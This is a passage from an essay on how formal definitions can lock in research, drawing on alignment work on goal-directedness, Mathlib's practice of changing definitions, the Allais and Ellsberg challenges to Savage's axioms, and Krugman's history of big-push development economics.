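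But we can ignore the exceptions only if we assume that a set of arrangements with zero volume also has zero probability. A standard result then implies that sets with an extremely small volume have an extremely small probability. Direct calculation in simple cases shows that the arrangements with an unusual pressure take up an extremely small volume, so the assumption explains the steady pressure without the theorem. Authors generally left this assumption unstated, and Schwartz thought that the complicated argument built on it hid how poorly anyone understood it.

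A reader of the economist David Glasner's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) objected that the fault lies with people who misinterpret what they have written down and don't question how they set up the framework. The objection seems right about blame, since Schwartz himself needed measure theory to find the gap in the argument about gases. But it doesn't refute his psychological claim that people question an assumption less once they have seen an impressive theorem built on it. Schwartz supports that claim with examples but no measurements.

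Researchers' attachment to their own models is even harder to establish. Shimi says that he and people like him get attached to any neat formalization they build. *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects* summarizes a psychological finding that sounds relevant. After choosing between two similar objects, people tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. However, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* shows that the standard experiment can produce this result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone gives two mugs the same score but really likes the blue one slightly more. She will probably choose the blue one, and when she scores the mugs again, she will probably score it higher. Simulations with noisy ratings and choices reproduced the pattern that the psychological theory predicts. So the evidence is shaky even for objects, and for theories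 we mostly have researchers' reports about themselves.

### The wrong standards

Even a researcher who isn't in love with a definition can fall into the other trap in Shimi's post, which is judging it by the wrong standards. Mathematicians admire sophisticated objects, elegance and generality, but in Shimi's experience, clarifying a concept in alignment mostly takes graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He mentions one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses more advanced tools. An elegant model that loses a crucial detail may be a useful simplification, but its elegance doesn't make up for the loss. Similarly, extending a definition to topological spaces is wasted effort if only Euclidean spaces will ever come up.

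Shimi gives little evidence that this has distorted published alignment research. He says excessive generality is not often a problem there, and worries more about its effect on newcomers.

Schwartz gives better examples, from physics. In one, a physicist asks a mathematician to solve an equation for the hydrogen atom. The mathematician says the question isn't well defined, specifies the exact space of functions, and solves it. The physicist then mentions being more interested in an equation with four or five additional small terms. Physicists treat their assumptions as convenient approximations, but the mathematician has taken them literally as axioms. Physicists need to know what happens if those assumptions are slightly wrong, and a solution that depends on them being exactly right may not help.

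Schwartz thinks little was lost in this case. The Dirac delta function was a worse case. Physicists have used it constantly since the 1920s to describe something concentrated at a single point, such as an electric charge. It is zero everywhere except at that point, yet the area under it is 1. No function can do this under the rigorous definition, so for decades mathematicians dismissed it as an amusing example of physicists' naivety, even though it worked. Eventually they realized that it was a "generalized function".

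### Questions that suit the model

Shimi wrote a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without starting from its applications. He retracted this in a follow-up, *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*. Without the applications, he had been unable to tell whether a digression was relevant.

He applies this to the habit of using optimal policies to represent AI systems with goals. An optimal policy always takes the best possible action, which makes the mathematics easier. If a chess player is optimal, we know that no other move was better than the one played, so we can work backwards to the player's goal without allowing for blunders. But probably nobody has built an optimal policy for any task too large to solve by enumeration. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well, but not optimally. Optimal play may also rely on obscure tricks that only an exhaustive search would find,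 so it isn't just competent play with fewer mistakes.

Shimi worries that researchers who focus on optimal policies may spend years on problems that arise only for those policies. They may also study a problem that competent but suboptimal systems share, yet notice it too late because they expect it only in optimal ones. Outsiders can check for this mechanism more easily than for attachment, since they can compare the systems in the theorems with the systems people build. It is still reasonable to start with the optimal case because it is easier, but it is a mistake to continue without asking whether the results hold for systems that are competent but not optimal.

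### Software users who avoided the structure

In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), the computer scientists Shipman and Marshall describe people who had to use a formalism too early and did not keep it. They draw on their experience designing and studying systems that required users to make the structure of their work explicit. NoteCards, a program for organizing ideas, required people to divide their notes into cards, title them and file them, often before they knew how the ideas fitted together. gIBIS, a tool for recording design discussions, required participants to label each contribution as an issue, a position or an argument. Aquanet let people define formal relations between pieces of information, but users doing a long analysis tended to put related items near each other on the screen instead of declaring the relation.

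Shipman and Marshall conclude that users were often unwilling or unable to state such structure, and that they rejected the formalism or worked around it. They recommend matching the amount of formalism to what users are trying to do, not removing it all, which would be impossible in a computer system. Their evidence comes from experience with many systems, not controlled comparisons.

It supports the claim that early structure gets in the way, but it counts against the idea that people generally cling to that structure. The users had a report to write or a product to design, so they noticed when the labels didn't help. A theorist who only studies a definition has no other task that the definition could get in the way of. This suggests that researchers are more likely to get locked into a definition when nobody is trying to use it for anything else.

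### The cost of changing a definition

Researchers may have reason to keep a definition they know is bad once other results depend on it, because changing it may mean reworking those results. The best evidence of this problem comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) report in *Growing Mathlib* that the library has 1.9 million lines of code and that changes to existing code are "exceedingly common". A change in one place can break proofs elsewhere in the library and in outside projects that use it. If keeping up with these changes becomes too much work, an outside project may never be able to contribute its results to Mathlib.

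The maintainers change definitions anyway. Mathlib used to have a single definition for systems with both an addition and an ordering that addition respects, such as the whole numbers from zero upwards. Mathematicians can strengthen the algebra (by allowing subtraction, say) or the ordering, and each combination needed its own definition. As the number of combinations grew, Lean had to search through more of them, so the maintainers separated the algebra from the ordering. Most changes are much smaller, often just a new name, and the old name keeps working for several months with a warning.

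Changing a result is harder in the ordinary literature than in a proof assistant such as Lean. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) quotes Riccardo Brasca, a Lean user, on a new theorem that made an assumption unnecessary. Lean would automatically flag every later theorem that could also drop the assumption. If Brasca instead extended a fifty-year-old paper from odd primes to all primes, he could not check every paper that had used it. Most alignment theory consists of papers and forum posts, so researchers who change a result in it have the same problem.

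When changing a formal model takes a lot of work, people often patch it instead. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026), which is about AI agents that formalize a theory in stages, warns that large-scale reworking often makes the final library worse because it introduces wrappers and coercions, code that converts between versions of a concept. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of AI-written Lean code, found that the agent struggled most with definitions. In one case, it named a definition after its intended use, although Mathlib already contained an equivalent.

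These are mostly problems of convenience, and a convenient definition can still misrepresent the idea. But they show why a poor definition gets harder to replace over time. The author can easily change it on the first day, but once a hundred theorems depend on it, someone has to repair a hundred proofs or write a patch.

### Lock-in or a shared standard?

A field also needs stable definitions. If everyone revised the meaning of "goal" each month, nobody could combine two results. Research on goal-directedness has a similar problem. Since Shimi's attempt, Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues have each proposed a different formal account. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic approaches, and asks how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. No definition has become entrenched, but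 we can learn little about one account from a theorem about another.

So neither a definition's age nor a known misfit is good evidence of lock-in. Physicists still use the basic Schrödinger equation for hydrogen, although they know it ignores spin and relativistic effects. Schwartz considered this healthy because physicists who look at the equation are aware of the missing terms. People who use a definition as a shared standard should likewise be able to say where it fails. Lock-in is more likely if they can't, or if they defend the definition only by listing the theorems that depend on it.

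Another sign is how researchers respond to counterexamples. The delta function eventually led mathematicians to widen their concept of a function. When Shimi renamed his definition "sufficient statistics", most of the formulas stayed the same. That did no harm in a new proposal, but repeatedly answering objections to an established definition by renaming it would be worrying. Researchers can also be right to set a counterexample aside, as zoologists were when they left whales out of their concept of a fish. An exclusion is suspicious when researchers learn nothing from it and their only reason for it is that the case doesn't fit the definition.

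Researchers can also repeat an important argument with a rival definition. If the conclusion still holds, the choice of definition matters less. If it doesn't, they need a better reason for their choice than that everyone uses it.

The term "mesa-optimizer" is a borderline case. It refers to a system that is produced by a search process, such as training, and that itself searches internally. Shimi says that people constantly complain about the concept, and he expects some dangerous systems to pursue goals without any internal search or explicit goal. People still use the concept, but they have also responded to the complaints. Abram Demski compared several ways to formalize the idea, and Shimi proposed using goal-directedness instead. This looks more like a provisional standard than lock-in. It would be lock-in if developers tested their models only for internal search and kept doing so after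 finding a model that pursued a harmful goal without it.

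## What happened when decision theory turned rational choice into axioms?

Decision theory is a good place to look for lock-in, because its main account of rational choice is more than seventy years old and has faced famous counterexamples for nearly all of that time. On this account, a rational person chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

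Suppose someone gives a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 10 to winning $100 and 15 to winning $400. A coin toss for $400 or nothing has an expected utility of 7.5, so she prefers a certain $100, even though the toss pays $200 on average. In symbols, a lottery p that gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

It isn't obvious that a rational person should care only about this average. She might, for example, give special attention to the worst outcome. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, derived the formula from simpler assumptions about preferences. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, sets out a slightly later version with three axioms:

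- *Ordering*: she can compare any two lotteries, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a clear preference.
- *Independence*: if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a mixture of p and any third lottery r to the same mixture of q and r.

For example, if she prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket, she should prefer a coin toss between the train ticket and an umbrella to a coin toss between the bus ticket and the umbrella. If ≽ means "is at least as good as", independence requires that for every α between 0 and 1,

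p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r

A *representation theorem* connects the axioms to the formula by proving that her preferences satisfy all three axioms exactly when there is some utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has to accept expected utility too. The theorem doesn't show that she calculates anything, or that a rational person has to satisfy the axioms.

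### The sure-thing principle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory that also covered horse races and elections. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described choices as acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. He proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, she behaves as if she had a probability for every event and maximized expected utility. We can then learn her probabilities from her bets. If she prefers a bet that wins a prize when England bats first in a cricket match to one that wins the same prize when Australia does, she thinks England is more likely to bat first.

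The axiom that caused the most trouble came from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. He thought hardly any other principle of choice was as easy to accept.

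Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that this principle is not itself one of Savage's axioms. It refers to what someone would prefer if he *knew* who would win, and Savage's formal theory had no term for knowledge. He used the principle to justify an axiom called P2, which mentions only preferences between acts. Take any event E and these four acts:

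| Act | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | a | c |
| g | b | c |
| f′ | a | d |
| g′ | b | d |

P2 requires that f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′. Since f and g both give c if E doesn't happen, replacing c with d in both acts should not change which one she prefers.

Deriving P2 from the businessman example requires the extra assumption that what a person would want if E happened doesn't depend on what they would have received if E hadn't happened. This assumption is easy to overlook because it makes no difference in the story about the property.

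### Lunch in Paris

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. The French economist Maurice Allais, who rejected expected utility, asked him over lunch to make two hypothetical choices. In the dollar amounts that Savage later used, they were:

| Choice | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| First | 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
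| Second | 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Many people do the same, and their reasons sound sensible. In the first choice, they don't want to risk a certain fortune, even for a chance at a much larger one. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10 per cent chance is almost as good as an 11 per cent chance, so they choose the gamble with the larger prize.

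No utility function allows both choices. We can set the utility of winning nothing to 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000)

and subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000)

But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means

0.10 u($2,500,000) > 0.11 u($500,000)

A dislike of risk doesn't explain Savage's choices within expected utility theory. The theory can represent a very cautious person by giving the larger prize only slightly more utility than the smaller one, but that person would choose Gambles 1 and 3.

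Mongin shows from the records of the symposium that Allais was interested in "the rational man" and not "the real man". Allais thought that a prudent person could choose Gambles 1 and 4 without being irrational. People often describe his example instead as an experiment that refuted a theory of behaviour.

### How Savage changed his mind

Savage accepted that he had to give up either his choices or his theory. He decided by imagining the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

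| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket was between 12 and 100, it made no difference which gamble he chose within each pair. So he considered only tickets 1 to 11, where both pairs offered the same choice: keep $500,000 or give it up for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the $500,000, so he now preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing the second preference "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choice.

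He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial until the man realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

Dietrich and colleagues looked for the error that Savage thought he had corrected, but found none in his original choice. He had understood the prizes and the probabilities and made no mistake in reasoning. When he looked at the ticket table, he formed a new preference for Gamble 3, which replaced his old preference for Gamble 4. P2 cannot explain why he gave up the old preference. It rules out choosing Gambles 1 and 4 together, but Savage could also have satisfied it by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

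On their account, Savage kept the preference he formed while looking at the table because he approved of that way of looking at the problem. They find this understandable, since his theory describes every choice as a table of states and consequences. But it makes his change of mind weaker evidence for the axiom, because the judgement he used to test the theory changed after he described the problem in the theory's own terms.

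The table is still useful because it shows what anyone who still wants Gambles 1 and 4 has to explain, which is why the prize on tickets 12 to 100 should affect a choice between gambles that share it. One answer is that losing with Gamble 2 would be worse than losing with Gamble 4, because the loser would know that she had turned down a certain fortune. A defender of P2 can reply that "nothing, with bitter regret" and "nothing" are then different consequences, so the choices don't violate the axiom. That reply saves P2, but if its defenders can always redescribe the consequences like this, no choice could count against the axiom.

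### Do people accept the axiom once someone explains it?

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave Allais's choices to 29 people, and 59 per cent chose as Savage first did. The rest preferred the safer gamble both times, which is consistent with P2. Each person then read an argument against their own choices. Those who had violated P2 read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S, and the others read a defence of Allais's position, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's. But the choices were hypothetical, and a sample of 29 people is too small to support firm conclusions.

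A larger replication, published in *Theory and Decision* in 2023, had 147 participants who played for real money. Before reading anything, 87 made choices consistent with the axiom and 60 violated it. After reading, 86 made consistent choices and 61 violated it.

Many people switched in each direction, which these totals don't show. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of 60 people switched to obeying the axiom, while 33 of the 87 who read Allais's argument stopped obeying it. Before the arguments, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, which corresponds to choosing Gambles 2 and 3. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one. Savage's argument therefore worked well on people with the opposite pattern, which nobody had defended, and on some who had followed Allais's, but Allais's argument won over about as many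 people.

An earlier experiment by the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck gave more support to Savage. They asked people which general principles they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 per cent picked the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of those people then violated it. When the experimenters showed them the conflict, 34 per cent changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the principle. People may find the principle more attractive in general terms than when they see what it implies for a particular gamble.

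These experiments count against the idea that people violate the sure-thing principle only because they haven't thought about it. But they can't establish what rationality requires. Savage thought of the principle as similar to a rule of logic, and he wouldn't have abandoned a rule of logic because a majority rejected it.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles came with known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young decision theorist, found a different problem that arises when people don't know the probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people don't obey Savage's axioms in such cases and don't want to.

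In the best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and you can choose between these bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. They know that A wins with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, but their chances with B and C depend on the unknown mixture.

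Suppose you prefer A to B and D to C, and you think black has some probability b. Then yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Preferring A to B means b is less than 1/3. Preferring D to C means 2/3 is greater than 1/3 + (2/3 − b), so b is greater than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions. Your choices also violate P2, because A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and C and D are the same bets except that both pay $100 if it is yellow.

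This was in one way a more serious problem for Savage than Allais's example. He had claimed that we could infer people's probabilities from their bets, and here people made bets that didn't correspond to any probabilities.

Howard Raiffa, a statistician who supported Savage, thought people only needed training. He rearranged Ellsberg's bets into a table, much as Savage had done with Allais's gambles, and reported that people who saw it then followed the axioms. Ellsberg objected that the rearrangement left out important information. The economist William Fellner found that many intelligent people still preferred the known probabilities after hearing both sides.

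### What Savage wrote in his letters

Savage never published a proper reply to Ellsberg. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, read his letters to find out what he thought. Ellsberg had reported that Savage deliberately violated his own axioms when he considered the urns in 1958. When Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist and close colleague, asked about this in 1962, Savage did not deny it and replied that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say.

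However, he told Fellner in 1962 that Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward for his purposes. A year later he wrote that his own assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though almost the best he knew how to propose. He didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones, and he trusted that he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". In 1964 he told de Finetti that they had somewhat exaggerated in claiming that anyone who doesn't act on definite probabilities risks unnecessary loss.

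Zappia suggests that Savage was cautious in public partly because he was still trying to persuade statisticians to use subjective probabilities at all. It would have been awkward to admit at the same time that these probabilities might sometimes be vague. This resembles lock-in, because Savage had a reason to defend the axioms that was unrelated to how well they fitted. But in private he could say where they failed, and he treated them as the best available theory, open to replacement.

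### Small worlds

Savage also put a limit on his theory that many of its later users ignored. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory is for people who can follow the first, which means listing every relevant state of the world in advance and working out what they would do in each. Savage called such a situation a *small world*, and thought using the theory to plan for everything at once would be "utterly ridiculous".

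The economist Ken Binmore explains the limit by asking where someone's probabilities come from. Suppose Alice starts with only gut feelings. She imagines each piece of evidence she might receive and asks what she would believe after seeing it. If the answers conflict, she adjusts them until they are consistent. Only then can she summarize them in a single set of starting probabilities and update it with Bayes' rule, which by that point just keeps track of judgements she has already made.

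Alice can do this for a card game but not for the future of physics or the world economy, where events may occur that she never thought of listing. She can't use Bayes' rule to work out how to respond to them. Binmore thinks many modern Bayesians have the process backwards, because they start with probabilities and treat updating them as all of rational learning.

He compares them to people who apply flat geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to almost exactly 180 degrees. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole has three right angles, or 270 degrees. Euclid's theorems are still valid, but they don't apply to that triangle. Binmore blames axiomatic presentation for hiding the same kind of mistake in decision theory. Savage stated the limit to small worlds in prose and not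 in an axiom, so people could use the theorem without coming across the limit.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) goes further and treats small worlds as something people construct. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance. The analogy works well for an insurer with records of thousands of similar houses. It is much weaker for someone deciding whether to emigrate, who can't list the ways her life might turn out and may not know how much she would value them. Other arguments may then be more convincing, and nobody can tell from the axioms alone whether the analogy is good.

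Limiting the theory to small worlds doesn't account for all the counterexamples. Ellsberg's urn contains only 90 balls, so it seems like a small world. Binmore replies that participants may suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw, which would make their real situation more complicated than the one described. Some experiments designed to reduce this suspicion found much less aversion to unknown probabilities. But even in those experiments, expected utility predicted choices reasonably well only after the experimenters excluded participants who failed some other test of consistency.

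These limits matter to alignment researchers because some of them use similar axioms to argue that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, argue that Savage's framework also has problems if an agent must be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including self-referential ones.

### Rivals that each give up an axiom

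Without the axioms, Allais could have said that careful people value certainty, and Savage could have agreed with him and carried on. With them, Savage had to change either his choices or his theory. Critics could also build alternatives by changing one assumption and keeping the others:

| Theory | What it gives up | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | Full independence | Giving extra weight to the worst outcome, as in Allais's choices |
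| Schmeidler's theory (1989) | Independence for some combinations of acts | Ellsberg's choices |
| Regret theory | Transitivity, the rule that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Caring about what the rejected option would have paid |
| Smith's upper and lower probabilities (1961) | The requirement to compare every pair of options | Refusing both sides of a bet |

David Schmeidler's theory shows how precise such a change can be. He kept independence only for acts that never rank two states in opposite orders. A bet on red makes red better than black, and a bet on black does the reverse, so his axiom doesn't restrict Ellsberg's choices. In his theory, the weights people give to events don't have to add up like probabilities. Someone could give red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/4 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and "red or yellow" 7/12. She would then prefer A to B, because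 1/3 is more than 1/4, and D to C, because 2/3 is more than 7/12.

In regret theory, a choice between two gambles depends on which prizes they would pay on the same ticket. Someone who follows the theory might choose Gambles 1 and 4 if each gamble had its own draw, yet satisfy P2 if a single draw decided both gambles, as in Savage's table. Savage assumed that his table only redescribed Allais's gambles. That is true if his axioms are right, but a regret theorist would say that he had changed the problem.

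It took decades to work out which assumption was in dispute. Mongin notes that participants at the Paris symposium often confused von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom with Savage's, although the two are not mathematically equivalent. Allais directed his example at the wrong one. Blaming independence also requires assuming that people treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries like a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggested that the disagreement might instead be about transitivity, or about whether only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses Allais's and Ellsberg's examples to explain what the axioms imply, without treating the examples as grounds for dismissing the axioms.

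The axioms therefore made the disagreement much clearer, but they also gave people a reason to dismiss judgements that didn't fit. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a rival theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, but even they called the departures from expected utility "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct them. Some economists later treated such departures as mistakes that public policy should help people avoid. Dietrich and colleagues object that violating an axiom shows only that a person's preferences conflict. A policymaker would need a further reason to think that a particular preference was the mistaken one before correcting it.

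Decision theorists also took a long time to respond. Allais's example became central to the field only around 1980, and Ellsberg's only with Schmeidler's work later that decade. We can't know whether they would have moved faster without the axioms, since the rival theories were made by changing them. But Savage's letters suggest one cause of the delay. He would not give up his system without a complete alternative, and neither Ellsberg nor Fellner could supply one. He died in 1971, eighteen years before Schmeidler published an axiom of the kind he had asked for. It was reasonable to keep using the old theory until a better one existed, but Ellsberg's urn was evidence that it fitted badly from the day he described it.

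## What did economics lose and gain by insisting on models?

Savage kept his axioms partly because nobody could offer him a complete theory to replace them. The demand for a complete theory also did damage in development economics, the study of how poor countries become richer. Economists stopped discussing some good ideas in that field for about a generation because nobody knew how to model them.

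Krugman, in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, calls these ideas "high development theory". They flourished from Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's 1943 paper to Albert Hirschman's 1958 book *The Strategy of Economic Development*. The main claim was that modernization reinforces itself. Factories are more productive than traditional workshops but have to pay higher wages, so they make money only if they sell a lot, which requires many people to already earn factory wages. A country could therefore stay poor even though factories would be profitable if enough of them opened together.

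Rosenstein-Rodan imagined 20,000 unemployed workers leaving the land for a large new shoe factory. They would spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory would probably lose money if it were the only one built. If factories opened in many other industries at the same time, the workers in each would buy what the others made. This was an argument for governments to coordinate investment in a "big push".

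The argument depends on economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of a pair of shoes falls as the factory makes more. Without them, someone could open a tiny shoe factory, sell to existing customers, and expand later. But economists at the time could model a whole economy only under perfect competition, in which every firm takes the market price as given. Such competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more unit. A factory with a large fixed cost can't survive at that price, because nothing is left to pay for the building. Real factories of this size have some power over their prices, but economists had no general theory of how a few large rivals set prices, let alone of an economy full of such firms.

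Krugman thinks that by 1970 at the latest, no journal would have published a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's. A referee would have said it made no sense because it assumed imperfect competition, which nobody could model. When Krugman was a student in the 1970s, the old ideas seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

One theory from the same period did survive. Arthur Lewis argued that poor countries have surplus labour in traditional work, which modern industry can draw on. The evidence for surplus labour was weak, and other development economists already assumed it. But Lewis left out economies of scale, so theorists could model his idea with the tools they had, and it led to a huge number of papers. Its success is the best evidence in Krugman's history that economists selected ideas partly by how easy they were to model.

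Krugman says the crisis was neither empirical nor ideological. Alacevich reports a different explanation: the experience of developing countries did not fit the models built for them, and many of the main policies had clearly failed. Both accounts could be partly right. Failed policies would explain why governments lost interest, but not why economists found the argument about scale meaningless rather than false.

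### Maps of Africa

Krugman compares this episode to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps got the coastline wrong but showed many features of the interior, including Timbuktu and the River Niger. They relied on second- or third-hand reports from travellers, so they also showed regions where men had mouths in their stomachs. By the eighteenth century the coastline was nearly perfect and the interior was almost empty, because mapmakers now accepted only what reliable people had measured with a sextant and compass. This standard removed the monsters, but also the real cities and rivers. Explorers filled in the interior in the nineteenth century, and the new maps were far better than the old ones.

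The comparison explains how higher standards can reduce what people in a field know, even if every individual decision looks sensible. A report of a great river six days south of the desert is poor evidence for drawing a line on a map, but it is a mistake to conclude from the blank space that there is no river.

### The big push with numbers

Economists began to model economies of scale in the mid-1970s, first in fields such as international trade. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) finally modeled Rosenstein-Rodan's idea. Krugman gives a simplified version that is easy to follow with numbers.

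Suppose an economy has 100 goods and 1,000 workers, or ten workers per good. People spend all their income and divide it equally among the goods. In traditional production, one worker makes one unit and earns 1, so each unit costs 1. A factory needs 4 workers before it can make anything, plus 0.3 of a worker for each unit. It has to pay a wage of 1.5 because workers won't leave traditional jobs for less.

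For each good, only one entrepreneur knows how to run a factory. She charges exactly 1, because traditional producers would undercut a higher price. She has no reason to charge less, since people spend a fixed share of their income on her good whatever it costs. Assuming a single entrepreneur for each good is rather artificial, but it avoids the problem earlier theorists could not solve, which was how large rivals would set their prices.

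| | A lone factory | Factories for every good |
|---|---|---|
| Units each factory sells | 10 | 20 |
| Workers it needs | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Wages it pays | 10.5 | 15 |
| Profit | −0.5 | 5 |

The lone factory makes the same ten units with seven workers instead of ten, but it still loses money because of the higher wage. The three workers it no longer needs can make other things, which raises the economy's total income by about 3. But people spread that extra income over all 100 goods, so the factory sells only about 0.03 units more.

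If every good comes from a factory, the same ten workers make 20 units. Wages of 15 and profits of 5 add up to an income of 20 per good, just enough to buy everything. Every factory makes a profit and everyone is better off than before, even though no entrepreneur would have started a factory alone.

With these numbers, the economy can get stuck only if the factory wage is between 10/7 (about 1.43) and 2. Below that range, a lone factory makes a profit, so industrialization starts by itself. Above it, factories lose money even if every industry has one. A factory breaks even when it sells about 10.9 units, which happens when a quarter of all goods come from factories. The government's push therefore has to start slightly more than a quarter of the industries, after which the others will find it profitable to follow.

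The model in the 1989 paper shows that an economy can be stuck even when everyone in it is rational and fully informed. Before then, many economists wrongly dismissed the big push as nonsense because they thought rational firms would simply adopt a better technology, while many non-economists wrongly thought a country could get stuck only because of culture, ignorance or short-sighted investors. The model also corrects the old verbal theory, which made the trap sound inevitable. In the model, the trap exists only for some wages and costs, so someone would have to measure them to find out whether a real country is in one.

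### Krugman's defence of silly models

Krugman blames the insistence on models for the lost generation, but still thinks economists were basically right to insist on them. He compares the big push model to an experiment by the meteorologist Dave Fultz, who put a pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable and heated the pan's rim. The pan had no oceans, mountains or seasons, but the water formed a steady flow near the rim like the trade winds, shifting eddies like storms, and a fast ribbon like the jet stream. Fultz found that rotation and a difference in temperature are enough to produce much of the weather's basic pattern.

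Krugman thinks people who reject models use metaphors instead, which are models they haven't examined. Hirschman and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal rejected the pressure for formal models on principle. Krugman admires Hirschman's book, but thinks its brilliance made it more destructive, because it led followers away from the only method that would eventually have vindicated them. He suspects that building models unavoidably causes a temporary loss of knowledge.

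But this looks avoidable from his account. The model is three pages long, with two equations and a diagram, and he says someone could apparently have written it in 1955. Even without it, journals could have kept publishing verbal arguments about scale.

His case is stronger when he describes the dangers of arguing without models. In a later passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, he recalls a time when "everyone knew" that poor countries should industrialize by replacing imports with their own products. People relied on loose historical reasoning, for example that America and Germany had done it.

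The new models had limits too. A critic writing for Evonomics complains that models like those in Krugman's trade theory gave so many different answers that robust predictions were hard to get. Krugman replied that their purpose was to bring neglected parts of reality into economics. That seems a fair defence of the big push model, which can show that a trap is possible but not which countries are in one.

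### Hirschman in Colombia

In *A Dissenter's Confession*, Hirschman explains why he distrusted this kind of economics. He had worked on the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave aid to European countries in proportion to their predicted trade and payments deficits. To persuade Congress, officials had to sound much more confident in their predictions than they were. They then pressured European governments to adopt policies that would make the predictions come true.

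In 1952 Hirschman became an adviser to Colombia's planning council. The World Bank wanted him to produce a plan with targets for investment, savings, growth and foreign aid. Experts believed they could calculate these from typical figures for other countries, without studying Colombia closely. Hirschman thought there was little the country needed less than a plan based on such "heroic" estimates.

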